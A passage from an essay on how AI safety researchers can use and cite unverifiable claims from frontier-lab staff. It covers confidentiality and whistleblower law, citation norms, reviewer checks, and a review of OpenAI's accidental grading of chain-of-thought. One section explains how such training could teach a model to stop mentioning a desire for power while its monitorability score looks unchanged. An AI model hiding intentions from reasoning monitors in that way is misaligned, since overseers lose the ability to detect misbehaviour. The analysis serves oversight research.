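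An Epoch employee replied that people will naturally use what they learn for the purposes they think are best, and that hiring only committed safety advocates would create an intellectual bubble. Others doubted that anyone could enforce such a restriction, because people can't set aside what they know when they start a new job. Patents and non-compete clauses only partly address this problem.

The most useful reply separated two norms. A doctor and patient both understand the doctor's narrow duty to keep specific facts about the patient confidential. The critics seemed to want a much broader duty, never to use information against the interests of whoever provided it. Under that norm, employees who left OpenAI because they thought it was unsafe could use their experience only in ways OpenAI liked. When a defender asked what the misuse had been, one critic answered that the three were recklessly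 accelerating AI.

That answer weakens the charge of misuse. Nobody in the exchange identified anything told in confidence that the three had exploited, or a promise they had broken, and starting a company that others consider harmful is a different offence from betraying a source. But the critics may still be right about the consequences, because people at labs will say less if they come to expect that listeners will use their remarks for purposes they hate, even if no listener has broken a promise.

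This is another reason for the researcher to ask his friend early on whether he may let her remark influence his work. If she would object to a paper that criticises her lab, he needs to know before she tells him more. He can then agree to a specific limit or decline to hear more, and neither has to guess later what the other understood.

### What staff risk by talking

A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee to share certain information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even when it is based only on public facts. The friend's remark is flattering to her lab, so it would probably not count as disparagement, but it could still breach her duty of confidentiality.

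*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned because he refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. After press coverage in 2024, the company removed such clauses from its standard exit papers and released former employees from theirs, unless the obligation was mutual. It also said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. When US senators asked whether it would also give up other penalties, such as barring former staff from company-approved share sales, its reply addressed only cancellation.

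Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards that the law offers whistleblowers.

OpenAI withdrew the exit terms, but staff can still lose their jobs over confidentiality. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing OpenAI's intellectual property. All three disputed the company's explanation and warned that the firings would discourage former colleagues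 from speaking.

In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers for violating clear policies on sensitive information and denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. The company mentions a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter covers, but doesn't describe it. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. That uncertainty alone gives employees a reason to be careful about talking to a researcher, particularly as OpenAI says it supports working with outside safety groups.

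### How a detail identifies a speaker

Anonymous sources rely on the researcher to leave out anything that would identify them. Suppose forty people at the lab know what the grader reads. If the paper mentions "an engineer on the reinforcement learning team", that might leave fifteen. If it adds that the conversation took place at a conference in March, perhaps three of those fifteen attended, and only one of them studied with the author. Each detail makes the claim slightly more credible but makes it much easier for the lab to identify the source.

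The employer may also have a short list of possible sources. Conjecture, for example, keeps a document for every secret or private project that records who knows about it. Any company with similar records can check who knew about the project that a published claim describes.

A person's role can have the same effect. StartupCafe's *OpenAI (ChatGPT) îndepărtează trei cercetători acuzaţi că au transmis informaţii sensibile* reports that OpenAI told the news agency AFP that one of the violations behind the October dismissals concerned information given to an outside evaluation group, which the company did not name. The article also describes Korbak as a known contact of METR, the evaluation organisation that investigated the July attack on Hugging Face. These facts don't show that he leaked anything. But if a claim about that investigation appeared in print, managers might first suspect the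 people known to deal with METR, even if someone else had made it. Careless anonymisation can therefore harm an innocent colleague as well as the source.

The friend's name is also harder to protect as more people learn it. Conjecture calculates that if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping its secrets, the chance that all of them do is only 21%. If four co-authors and two editors of a paper learn the friend's name, and each has a 95% chance of keeping it secret, there is a 26% chance that at least one of them reveals it. The calculation assumes that each person's chance is independent of the others', but it gives the researcher a good reason to tell at most one co-author.

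### What whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the most specific American law in force for staff at frontier labs. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains how the law adds to the state's existing rules. Any employee with reasonable cause to believe that a lab has broken the law, including SB 53, can report the violation to a government agency or to a manager with authority over them, and the lab may not retaliate. Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents can also report some dangers that break no law. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

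The protection for lawful dangers applies only if the employee has reason to believe in a specific and substantial danger from a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping to create a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A cyberattack that a model carries out on a person's instructions does not count, however large the damage.

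Many of the people who might see a problem have no protection either. Changes to SB 53 removed contractors from its whistleblower provisions, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Outside evaluators also get no protection from retaliation. Even an employee who uses the internal channel in good faith may have no claim under SB 53 if the lab identifies and punishes her, because protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause, a stricter standard. The state can fine a lab up to $10,000 per violation, a trivial sum for a company with revenue above $500 million, although the employee can also sue for damages.

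None of this would help the friend, because rewarding a model only for its answers is legal and hardly a catastrophic danger, and she told a university researcher instead of an authority. If her lab had published a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, the law would protect her for reporting it to the state's Attorney General but not for telling the researcher at dinner.

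Other American measures also direct staff towards officials. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* describes a confidential portal where AI workers can report unsafe or illegal conduct to New York's Attorney General. The state's new AI safety law, the RAISE Act, takes effect only in January 2027. In Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover contractors as well as current and former employees, and would protect reports of dangers that a company had failed to address. But Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported in November that the bill was still pending, after its sponsor tried to fast-track it in September.

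In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act voids any contract term to the extent that it tries to prevent a protected disclosure. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* explains that, for a disclosure to be protected, the worker must reasonably believe that it is in the public interest and tends to show a failure such as a crime, a breach of law or a danger to health and safety. A DeepMind employee who doubted that Google could enforce its lifetime clause still thought it would intimidate people. The British government plans to let victims of crime or workplace harassment speak freely despite non-disclosure agreements, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Wynn-Williams on UK NDA Ban* (2026). Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta executive, has urged the government to go further so that AI insiders can speak too.

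## How private claims are cited in papers

If the friend lets the researcher print her remark, the researcher still has to decide how much to reveal about its source. A *personal communication* is a citation to a conversation, letter or message that readers cannot retrieve. Of the several ways to include a private claim in a paper, it tells readers the most about the source. The table gives invented wording for six of these ways, starting with the most open.

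| Form | What the paper might say | Who said it | When | With what access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named personal communication | "The grader reads only final answers (J. Smith, Example Lab, personal communication, 4 March 2026)." | Name and employer | Exact day | Only what her employer and job title suggest |
| Unnamed personal communication | "The grader reads only final answers (employee of a frontier lab, personal communication, March 2026)." | Type of employer | Month | Works at a lab, perhaps not on the grader |
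| Hearsay | "We have heard that some labs grade only final answers." | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Acknowledgement | "We thank J. Smith of Example Lab for helpful discussions." | A name, but no claim attached to it | Some time before publication | Employer only |
| Bare assertion | "Frontier labs grade only final answers." | No sign that anyone did | Unknown | Unknown |
| Unexplained threat model | "We assume that training puts no pressure on the reasoning." | No sign that anyone did | Unknown | Unknown |

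### What readers can recover

If a citation names the source, readers can look up her job, consider her motives and write to her. But "J. Smith, Example Lab" doesn't show whether she wrote the grader she describes or heard about it from someone else. An author could add that in a few words, though the usual citation formats don't require it.

Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, described under his own name what the company had privately told him about his dismissal. Readers know who he is, roughly when the exchange happened and that he was part of it, and OpenAI could reply with its own account. But he had already lost his job, so the threat of dismissal that keeps most lab employees anonymous no longer applied to him.

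Shlegeris's 2026 post on inside information contains several of the less open forms of citation. When he writes that the lab employees he asked gave estimates similar to his own, he is citing unnamed personal communications. Readers learn roughly where these people work and what he asked them. Access isn't a problem, because he asked for their own opinions. The weak point is selection, since people who talk to Shlegeris may think like him.

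His remark about what OpenAI thought its competitors knew is hearsay, though he warns readers that he is repeating it. The story may have started with someone at OpenAI or with a rival guessing about OpenAI, and readers can't tell how many people passed it on.

Shlegeris also thinks OpenAI's staff were the first to see the limits of scaling up reinforcement learning. He presents this as his own opinion, which is honest, but a reader can't tell whether he worked it out from published results or somebody told him.

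An acknowledgement can name a lab employee without showing whether she supplied the paper's central premise or corrected its spelling. Authors can be more specific. Juan Gorraiz, a bibliometrics researcher at the University of Vienna whose study of personal communications appears below, thanks a named colleague for help with his introduction and his search for references. A vague acknowledgement can also expose an anonymous source. If a paper's acknowledgements name three people at one lab and its text cites "a lab employee", the lab can start looking for the source among those three.

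Bare assertions are harder to assess because readers can't tell that there was a source. When the critics discussed earlier say that typical lab employees have forecast badly, some may be describing what they saw inside a lab, and others may be repeating what former colleagues told them. The plural in "labs do this" can also mislead, because the claim may rest on a conversation about one team at one company. Unsourced numbers look especially reliable, as when the CodeFusion paper gave a size for ChatGPT without a citation.

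A threat model describes the dangers that a piece of research is meant to guard against, including what the researchers assume about the system. Every threat model needs some assumptions, and nobody expects a citation for each one. One author may assume that training puts no pressure on the reasoning because a friend at a lab said so, and another because it makes the experiment simpler, but their papers would look the same. Readers therefore can't identify real examples from the text unless an author later explains where an assumption came from. Conjecture's internal rules would lead to papers that rely on private claims without citing them, since staff may work with private information but not publish it.

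Omitting a private claim's source does less harm when the conclusion doesn't depend on that source. tlevin's 2025 post on claims about powerful institutions uses an invented speaker, Alice, and an unnamed institution. Readers can judge the argument about Alice's incentives without knowing what real conversations, if any, prompted the post.

### The rules for personal communications

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes guidance that many medical journals follow. Its *Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal* tells authors to avoid citing personal communications unless they provide essential information not available from a public source. Authors who cite one must give the person's name and the date of the communication in brackets in the text. For scientific articles, they also need the source to give written permission and confirm that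 the statement is accurate.

That confirmation would be very useful for a dinner remark, because the friend could put back any qualification that the researcher had dropped.

American Psychological Association (APA) style treats emails, text messages, phone calls, interviews, memos, unrecorded lectures and similar material as personal communications. According to an eCampusOntario student guide, authors cite these in the text but not in the reference list, because readers can't retrieve them. The citation gives the person's initials and surname and as exact a date as possible. The only other element, according to University of Nevada, Reno's *APA Citation Guide (7th Edition)*, is the words "personal communication". An author can therefore follow APA style without saying where the source works or what the source has seen.

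Dove Medical Press' *Editorial Policies* also exclude personal communications from the reference list and make authors responsible for getting permission. The publisher's sample citation includes the source's institution and whether the message was an email, which APA's does not.

LetPub's *How to Cite Personal Communications in a Scientific Manuscript* reports that *Nature Communications* allows citations of personal communications if the author states that the source gave permission, but that *Science* doesn't allow them at all. LetPub sells editing services and doesn't speak for either journal, so authors should check the journals' current instructions.

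The rules also conflict over what a personal communication may support. ICMJE permits one only when the information is essential, because it wants to stop authors from citing a conversation when they could cite a document. The United States Geological Survey (USGS), a government science agency, wants to stop conclusions from resting on something nobody can examine. Its *Under what circumstances may "personal (written or oral) communications" be cited* limits personal communications to auxiliary information that others don't need to replicate the results or to evaluate the data behind the conclusions. If the remark about the grader were an essential premise of the researcher's paper, he could cite it with his friend's name under ICMJE's rule, but the USGS rule would seem to forbid it even with the name.

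Permission rules differ in scope too. The Council of Science Editors' *Editor Roles and Responsibilities* asks for permission, usually in writing, from each individual identified as a source. Read literally, this doesn't cover a friend whom the paper never identifies, although she may have more to lose than a named source. The University of Baghdad's *Acknowledgment of Sources*, a policy for one of its journals, is much broader and bars authors from using or reporting information from a private conversation without explicit written permission. Under that wording, the researcher would need his friend's written permission just to let her remark influence his choice of topic, though an editor probably couldn't detect a breach.

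ICMJE's *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2026) require authors to submit permission from anyone they acknowledge for a contribution. This protects a lab employee from appearing to endorse a paper she disagrees with, but it doesn't make the author explain what the employee contributed.

These rules don't apply to forum posts, and AI safety researchers publish much of their work on forums. Shlegeris, for example, didn't have to satisfy a journal editor before publishing what he had heard about OpenAI.

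### How often researchers cite conversations

Authors often list personal communications as references despite the ban on doing so. Gorraiz (2025), in *From Essential to Obsolete*, searched the reference lists in Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for the years 1971 to 2024. He found 95,580 documents that cited something labelled as a personal communication. The labels on the 65,544 cited items he examined were very inconsistent. In 95 of them, the term was misspelled as "Personnel communication", and about 45% read only "Personal communication", without specifying a letter, a call or a meeting.

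The number of such citations peaked around 2012, but as a share of all publications in the database, they have declined since the 1970s, and more sharply after the late 1990s. Gorraiz suggests that email, preprints and online archives gave researchers more formal and traceable things to cite. He admits that his data can't show what caused the decline.

The search covered only reference lists, where APA and Dove tell authors not to put personal communications, so it missed conversations cited correctly, in the text alone. The study is therefore a better measure of how often authors break the rule than of how often they cite conversations, and the decline could partly mean that more authors now follow the rule. Gorraiz says there is no evidence of stricter enforcement, but authors might have changed their habits without it.

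Medical papers made up 9.7% of the publications that listed personal communications but 17.3% of the database, so they listed them at about 0.56 times the average rate. The rate was 0.46 times the average in biochemistry and related fields, 1.86 times in computer science and 2.05 times in social sciences.

The computer science figure would be the most relevant to AI, but it may be too high because engineers also use "personal communications" to mean mobile phones and similar technology. Gorraiz removed two wireless journals with the phrase in their titles, which cut the number of citing documents from 232,429 to 95,580, but some conference proceedings on the same technology may have remained. He found 9,972 items with the phrase near the word "conference", compared with 775 for "email". He thinks this suggests that researchers cite many informal exchanges at conferences, but many of the items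 could be about phones.

Gorraiz did not contact the people cited to ask whether they had said what the papers claimed. In related work, some medical researchers have measured how often authors answer questions about their own published studies. In *Evaluating the effectiveness, efficiency, cost and value of contacting study authors*, a case study from a systematic review, 43% of the authors contacted replied. The paper compares this with 73% and 7.6% in two earlier studies. *A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses* reports that almost half of its requests got no answer. The odds of a reply were about eight times as high when the person asking knew an author personally. At that ratio, if half of strangers got a reply, nearly 90% of acquaintances would.

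Personal communications are probably harder to check than these figures suggest. The people contacted had put their names on the work, and many had published an address for questions. Someone a paper quotes in passing has less reason to reply. Even a source who replies may not be able to confirm the claim, because they may have forgotten the conversation or remember it differently.

### Why the rules don't fit lab staff

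The rules work reasonably well for a scientist who mentions an unpublished result to a colleague at another university, because she usually wants the credit, her employer doesn't mind, and a sceptical reader can email her. A lab employee who describes her company's training methods usually wants to stay anonymous because her employer would probably object, so readers can't contact her.

Every citation format requires the source's name, including the new standard Gorraiz proposes for personal communications, which begins with the person, followed by the year and the type of communication. After a case in which someone plagiarised peer reviewers' comments, he also suggests treating such comments as personal communications and crediting the reviewer. Reviewers are often anonymous, so an author trying to credit one would face the same difficulty as the researcher. But a journal editor knows who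 the reviewer is, while the researcher may be the only one who knows who his friend is.

The rest of the citation is also dangerous for her. APA style calls for as exact a date as possible, and an exact date could match a conference or a dinner that other people remember. Dove's sample includes the institution, which would name the friend's lab. Written permission protects a named source from an author who exaggerates, but it requires an anonymous source to create a document showing that she disclosed something. If she sends it from a work account, her employer may be able to read it. It is safer for her to check the exact wording in person and agree to it aloud, although the researcher would then have no proof of her permission.

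Even if a source agreed to be named, a reader who contacted her might learn nothing. Her contract could prevent her from answering, and a question to the lab's press office might lead the lab to search for other leaks.

An author who follows the rules must therefore leave the claim out or use it without citing it. An editor who enforces them will ask for a name on seeing "employee of a frontier lab, personal communication", but may accept "frontier labs grade only final answers" because it contains no citation to object to. The rules can thus lead authors to tell readers less about where a claim came from.

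When an author can't name the source of a private claim, an editor would do better to require an accurate label, and to make the author weaken any conclusion that depends on the claim, than to reject unnamed sources. There is still a good case for rejecting them, because a dishonest author could invent a lab employee and even an honest author might stop looking for better evidence. But a claim with no source at all is just as easy to invent, and it doesn't warn the reader.

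### A sentence the researcher could print

Suppose the friend has seen the grader's code, and she knows that it receives only final answers for maths and programming problems. The researcher, who is writing with a co-author, could put this in the paper:

> In the first half of 2026, one person with first-hand knowledge of a frontier lab's grader told one of us that the grader received only the model's final answer when scoring maths and programming problems. This person approved this wording and asked us not to name them.

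"First-hand knowledge" describes the source's access without revealing her job or team. If she had only heard about the grader from a colleague, the correct phrase would be "second-hand knowledge". "One person" makes it clear that there was a single source. Giving the half-year shows how old the claim is without identifying a particular dinner. "Maths and programming problems" limits the claim to what she could have seen for herself.

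Leaving out the lab's name helps protect the source, but it means nobody can use the claim to decide whether to trust the reasoning of a particular company's model. The claim would still be enough for the conditional paper described earlier, which needs only some reason to think that at least one lab trains this way. Even without the lab's name, colleagues will guess who the source is if they know that the researcher has only one friend at any frontier lab, and in that case he should leave the claim out.

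Readers would still have to take his word that the person exists, that she had the access he describes and that she approved the sentence. She may have misunderstood the code, or the lab may have changed the grader before the paper appeared. Readers also wouldn't know from the sentence whether another stage of training rewards the reasoning.

Anonymity also makes it hard to count sources across papers. If the same person makes a claim to two researchers and both publish it, readers will see two papers that each cite one person with first-hand knowledge and won't be able to tell that it is the same person.

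## What reviewers and readers can check

Suppose the researcher leaves out his source and submits a paper containing the sentence "Frontier labs grade only final answers." A university reviewer who has never seen a lab's training code can still check how much of the paper depends on that sentence, even though she can't find out whether it is true.

### Deleting the premise

A reviewer can cross out a private claim about a lab and reread the argument without it. If the conclusion still follows, the claim was background, and the reviewer need only ask the author to mark it as unconfirmed. Otherwise, the claim is an essential premise for which the author has given no evidence.

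Suppose the paper argues like this:

1. The author trained a small open model with a grader that read only answers, and the model's reasoning stayed informative.
2. Frontier labs grade only final answers.
3. People can therefore rely on the reasoning of frontier models to reveal misbehaviour.

Without step 2, the experiment is still valid, but nothing connects step 3 to any lab. The reviewer can also see that the experiment supports only the claim that reasoning stayed informative in a small model trained this way. Even with step 2, the argument needs the unstated premise that a very large model would respond to this training as the small one did.

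If a paper contains several unsourced claims, a reviewer should check whether its conclusion holds with all of them removed at once. Suppose a paper makes one unsourced claim and also says, without a source, that labs test their models' reasoning for distortion before release. The conclusion might hold if only one claim is removed, because the other still seems to support it, but fail if both are.

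If an author presents an experiment as important because labs train models the same way, deleting that claim leaves the finding intact but removes most of the reason to care about it. ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, asks reviewers to rate soundness and significance separately, so a reviewer could mark the paper down on significance alone.

The test involves deleting sentences, so it can't detect a private claim that the paper leaves out. For example, the researcher may have decided how long to train his small model because of something his friend said, without mentioning it in the paper.

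### What the conferences ask of reviewers

The machine learning conferences ICML and NeurIPS don't seem to have a rule specifically about unsourced claims on company practice, and neither does ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for the leading conferences on language processing. But their general instructions give reviewers grounds to object.

ACL Rolling Review has the most direct rules. Authors must support every claim with evidence or argument, or clearly mark it as speculation, and they must state all their assumptions. Its advice to reviewers also comes close to the deletion test. Criticizing a paper for leaving something out is valid only if the author's argument depends on what is missing, since reviewers can always say that some addition would make a paper more complete.

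ICML asks reviewers to rate whether the evidence adequately supports a paper's central claims. Reviewers judge position papers, which argue for a view about the field, on whether they reason clearly and give evidence where appropriate. These papers must also include a section on credible opposing views.

NeurIPS also asks whether claims are well supported. In its mandatory paper checklist, it tells authors to point out strong assumptions and explain how well their results hold up if those assumptions fail. The researcher would have to say what happens to his conclusion if the grader also reads the reasoning. This shouldn't count against him, because NeurIPS tells reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations. For theory papers, however, it has reviewers judge assumptions partly by the norms of the existing literature, so an assumption that many authors share could pass even if none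 of them has evidence for it.

The rules on closed models, which outsiders can use but not inspect, mostly concern a paper's own experiments. NeurIPS accepts that authors may be unable to release proprietary code or give everyone access to a model, but it wants other researchers to have some way to reproduce or verify the results. ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers to request a comparison with a closed model only if it bears directly on the authors' claim, partly because outsiders know so little about these models. Neither rule covers a paper that describes how a lab trained its model but reports no experiments on that model. The researcher could comply fully by releasing his small model and all his code, but this would add no support for step 2.

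### Accept, soften, confirm or reject

If the reviewer accepts the sentence because she has heard the same thing herself, she may be relying on a source that is not independent of the author's. Accepting it also lets later authors cite the paper for a claim that nobody has checked.

She could instead ask for a conditional conclusion, which holds only *if* a lab grades this way. This is usually the best choice, for the reasons given earlier for the conditional paper. People who summarise the paper may drop the "if", so she should ask for it to appear in the abstract as well as the discussion. An author who agrees may also look less ambitious than a rival whose less careful reviewer lets the same premise be stated as fact.

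Reviewers could also ask the editor to confirm the source in confidence. At a conference, the area chair, who oversees a paper's reviews, would do this. The author would give the chair the source's name, and the chair would contact her and tell the reviewers only whether she had confirmed the claim. This would make it harder to invent a source, but an employee who confirmed the claim could still be mistaken about it.

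Conference reviewing is badly suited to checking an author's private sources because it is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers don't know each other's identities. ICML rejects papers that reveal their authors' identities, even implicitly. NeurIPS bars identifying information from authors' replies to reviewers as well, and both conferences tell authors to leave acknowledgements out of their submissions. If a paper names J. Smith of Example Lab as the source of a claim, a reviewer who knows Smith's friends may work out who wrote the paper. Under ACL Rolling Review's rules, a reviewer who guesses an author's identity has to disclose this and may need to hand the paper to someone else.

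The friend could suffer more than the author. If ICML accepts a paper, it publishes the original submission along with the reviews and the authors' replies, so deleting her name from the final version would not remove it from the public record. At ICML, senior area chairs and program chairs can also read a reviewer's private note to the area chair. NeurIPS keeps a submission away from reviewers and chairs who share an employer with its authors, but the friend is not an author, so the area chair who received her name could work at her lab.

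NeurIPS forbids reviewers to discuss a submission with outsiders, and ICML requires the program chairs' approval first, so a reviewer can't freely ask her own lab contact about a paper. She might be allowed to ask a general question that doesn't mention the paper, but the answer would be another private claim that the author couldn't examine.

The remaining option is to reject the paper, which keeps the claim out of the proceedings but excludes a sound experiment too. Like strict citation rules, rejection gives authors a reason to hide the premise next time. It makes most sense when the conclusion depends on the claim and the author refuses to weaken it.

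The reviewer doesn't have to choose before hearing from the author. ICML wants reviewers to ask questions whose answers could change their evaluation, and to explain how. She could write:

> What is the basis for the claim that frontier labs grade only final answers? If there is a public source, please cite it. If the source is a private individual, please describe what access they have without identifying them or yourselves, and make the conclusion conditional on the claim. If there is no source, please call the claim an assumption. I would raise my soundness score in any of these cases if the conclusion matches the evidence.

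### Research that skips formal review

Much AI safety research never goes through this process. Golechha, Black and Bloom, who work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, published follow-up experiments on reinforcement learning and misleading reasoning directly on LessWrong. Posting there makes results public sooner, and lab employees who know that a claim is wrong can reply in the comments. A reader can also ask a friend at a lab about the post without breaking a confidentiality rule. But nobody has to review a post before it appears, and its author can ignore awkward questions.

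Readers of forum posts and blogs can apply the deletion test themselves. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* mainly criticizes Anthropic, but it also applauds OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' reasoning free of training pressure, and adds that Redwood had heard of people at OpenAI putting a lot of effort into this. OpenAI later disclosed that graders had accidentally read the chain of thought in some training runs for released models. Deleting what Redwood had heard weakens only the praise for OpenAI and leaves the criticism of Anthropic untouched. What Redwood had heard may still have been true, since people at OpenAI could have worked hard to prevent this mistake and made it anyway.

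### Three readings of OpenAI's evidence

Before publishing that disclosure in 2026, OpenAI sent Redwood Research a draft. In it, OpenAI argued that the accident had probably done little harm to monitorability, meaning how well people can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) mostly agrees. Its author thought OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that news of the accident would otherwise have given him about deploying the affected models. He didn't mean that the models were 80% likely to be undamaged.

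OpenAI's main evidence was that letting graders see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards they gave, and that the company's monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. These results made a large effect unlikely, but a small one could have gone undetected in both measurements. For example, two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time just because their instructions differ slightly. If seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the scores, nobody would notice it amid that disagreement.

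The reviewer described how damage could have gone unnoticed in a scenario where a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected training attempts and the grader penalizes only those attempts. The model would learn to stop mentioning the desire, but its monitorability score would stay the same because the rest of its reasoning wouldn't change. OpenAI staff told him they thought this was unlikely but "could not share justification".

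He also knew that OpenAI was withholding the scale of its reinforcement learning because the figure is commercially sensitive. He calls the scale the most important fact missing from the post. The affected grader scored only 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the models involved, but in an enormous training run that can still be a lot of training. He supposes the run might have covered ten trillion tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. If seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the grader's scores, the changes would have affected about 1.5 billion tokens. That could exceed the training in almost all the published research on how quickly such pressure damages reasoning.

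Readers can't check the ten trillion, but they can check this multiplication and others in the review, one of which is wrong. For the scenario about power, Redwood Research gives the affected share of all attempts as 1.5 in 10,000, but 0.1% of 1.5% is 1.5 in 100,000. The correct figure makes the pressure in that scenario ten times weaker, which helps OpenAI's case, though outsiders can't tell whether it helps enough without knowing the total.

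The review then considers three ways to treat the missing information:

- A reader who *assumes the best* supposes that the unknown facts probably support OpenAI's argument. The post then looks very reasonable.
- A reader who *ignores undefended evidence* draws conclusions only from what OpenAI has shown. The post looks somewhat worse, because in several places staff say that something is fine without sharing their reasons. The reviewer's own assessment is closest to this reading.
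- A reader who *assumes the worst* asks whether the evidence would still be convincing if OpenAI had selected it to reassure people. The reviewer says it would not be convincing at all.

The second reading applies the deletion test to an entire document. It gives the unexplained assurance a likelihood ratio of 1 and keeps the published measurements at full weight. The third reading discounts the measurements too, because the company may have chosen which ones to publish. Suppose a company runs ten independent tests on a damaged model, and each has a 20% chance of looking reassuring anyway. The chance that at least two look reassuring is 62%, so a company that publishes only its best two results will often have two reassuring ones. If it had run only two tests, the chance that both looked reassuring would be 4%. These figures are invented and aren't evidence about OpenAI's conduct, but they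 show why an outsider would want to know how many tests a lab ran.

The right reading depends on what the reader is deciding. A researcher choosing his next project can assume the best. Someone deciding whether a lab may deploy a dangerous model should be much closer to assuming the worst, particularly if the lab will profit from it.

The reviewer also improved the evidence. At first he struggled to evaluate the main claims because the draft left out crucial information. He asked about it, and OpenAI edited the post to answer all of his most important questions. This helped more than a private explanation would have, because later readers could use the new facts without trusting Redwood.

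He also suggested that OpenAI publish the average difference between rewards from graders that saw the reasoning and rewards from graders that didn't, divided by the normal spread of rewards. This would show how strongly the reasoning affected training without revealing how much training took place. By his rough estimate, if the effect were one ten-thousandth as large as the normal spread, a million training attempts would change the reasoning about as much as 100 attempts in which the reward depended only on the reasoning. He admits that labs probably know far more than he does about whether the effect scales this way. He also wanted OpenAI to repeat some of its experiments on the trait that worried him, rare mentions of bad intentions, because the originals tested other traits, such as how confident the reasoning sounds.

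This kind of review is a limited check on a lab. OpenAI chose to share the draft and could have refused to answer questions. Redwood hopes for more work of this sort and invites other companies to get in touch, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them. The reviewer also had less evidence than outside bodies that examine a lab's confidential evidence in full. But he published his reasoning along with his verdict, so a reader who trusts OpenAI less than he does can reach a harsher conclusion from the same facts.

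### A paper built on an unnamed firm's data

Expert readers can also be too trusting, as they were with a widely praised economics paper. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a study of an AI tool that a large American company, which he didn't name, had supposedly introduced for 1,018 of its scientists. With the tool, the scientists appeared to discover 44% more materials and file 39% more patents. According to The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu called the work "fantastic" and his MIT colleague David Autor said he was "floored". A leading economics journal had reportedly asked for a revised version, a step that often comes before acceptance.

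MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. Acemoglu and Autor, whom Toner-Rodgers thanked in a footnote to the paper, said the same in a joint statement. Dugan and Lahart report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* (2025) that Toner-Rodgers told fellow students that his data were real but that he had faked an agreement to use them after the company tried to withdraw. Corning and 3M, two of the few firms that might fit his description of the company, said they had not run the experiment or given him data. MIT could not publish its investigation's findings because of privacy law and its own policy, so readers have to take part of the correction on trust too.

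The deletion test would have shown that this paper depended entirely on the unnamed company's data, since none of its findings remain without it. A conditional version, describing what AI did for those scientists if the numbers are real, would be useless. The two economists who praised the paper found it convincing, but their praise was not evidence that either of them had spoken to the company.

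An editor's confidential check might not have helped. If the editor had asked for proof of permission, Toner-Rodgers could have supplied the fake agreement. Dugan and Lahart also report that he had apparently registered the web address corningresearch.com, which Corning later won control of. Whoever controlled the address could have sent emails that seemed to come from the company, although it isn't publicly known whether anyone did. An editor confirming a source should therefore find the contact details independently. This is easy with a company, but to reach the researcher's friend, an editor she doesn't know might have to call her lab and ask for her by name.

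Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, had no access to the data when he raised the alarm with Acemoglu and Autor in January 2025. He thought the technology sounded too good for the date when the company supposedly introduced it, and he wondered why a firm with such a valuable tool wasn't boasting about it. After MIT's announcement, The BS Detector, a blog by a materials scientist, listed more warning signs. Almost every result was clear and significant, and the author had used a very difficult method for comparing crystal structures with little explanation of how he did it. His advisers might have noticed other problems by comparing drafts, in which Dugan and Lahart found that the number of research teams fell from 421 in April 2024 to 221 in September.

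Some of this is hindsight. The blogger didn't open the paper when it first appeared because the main finding sounded reasonable. A physicist who works on computational materials science admits in *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted, is possibly fraudulent* that they read the paper and took its findings at face value.

The critics could at least examine the study's details, such as the number of scientists, the kinds of materials and the dates. The claim "Frontier labs grade only final answers" gives a sceptic almost nothing to compare with other evidence. The longer sentence suggested earlier for the researcher's paper is somewhat better, because it specifies a half-year and two kinds of problem. An employee who knew that her lab's maths grader read the reasoning during that period could at least reply that the claim was wrong about her lab.

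## How unsourced beliefs about labs come to be taken as fact

Employees who could correct a false claim about their lab often say nothing, and authors who need a fact about a lab often copy it from whoever stated it last. Both habits can produce a *folk belief*, a belief about lab practice that many people in a field hold but nobody can trace to a source. Examples include a 2022 belief about how OpenAI had trained its model text-davinci-002, and beliefs about how large ChatGPT and GPT-4 are.

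### Months without an objection

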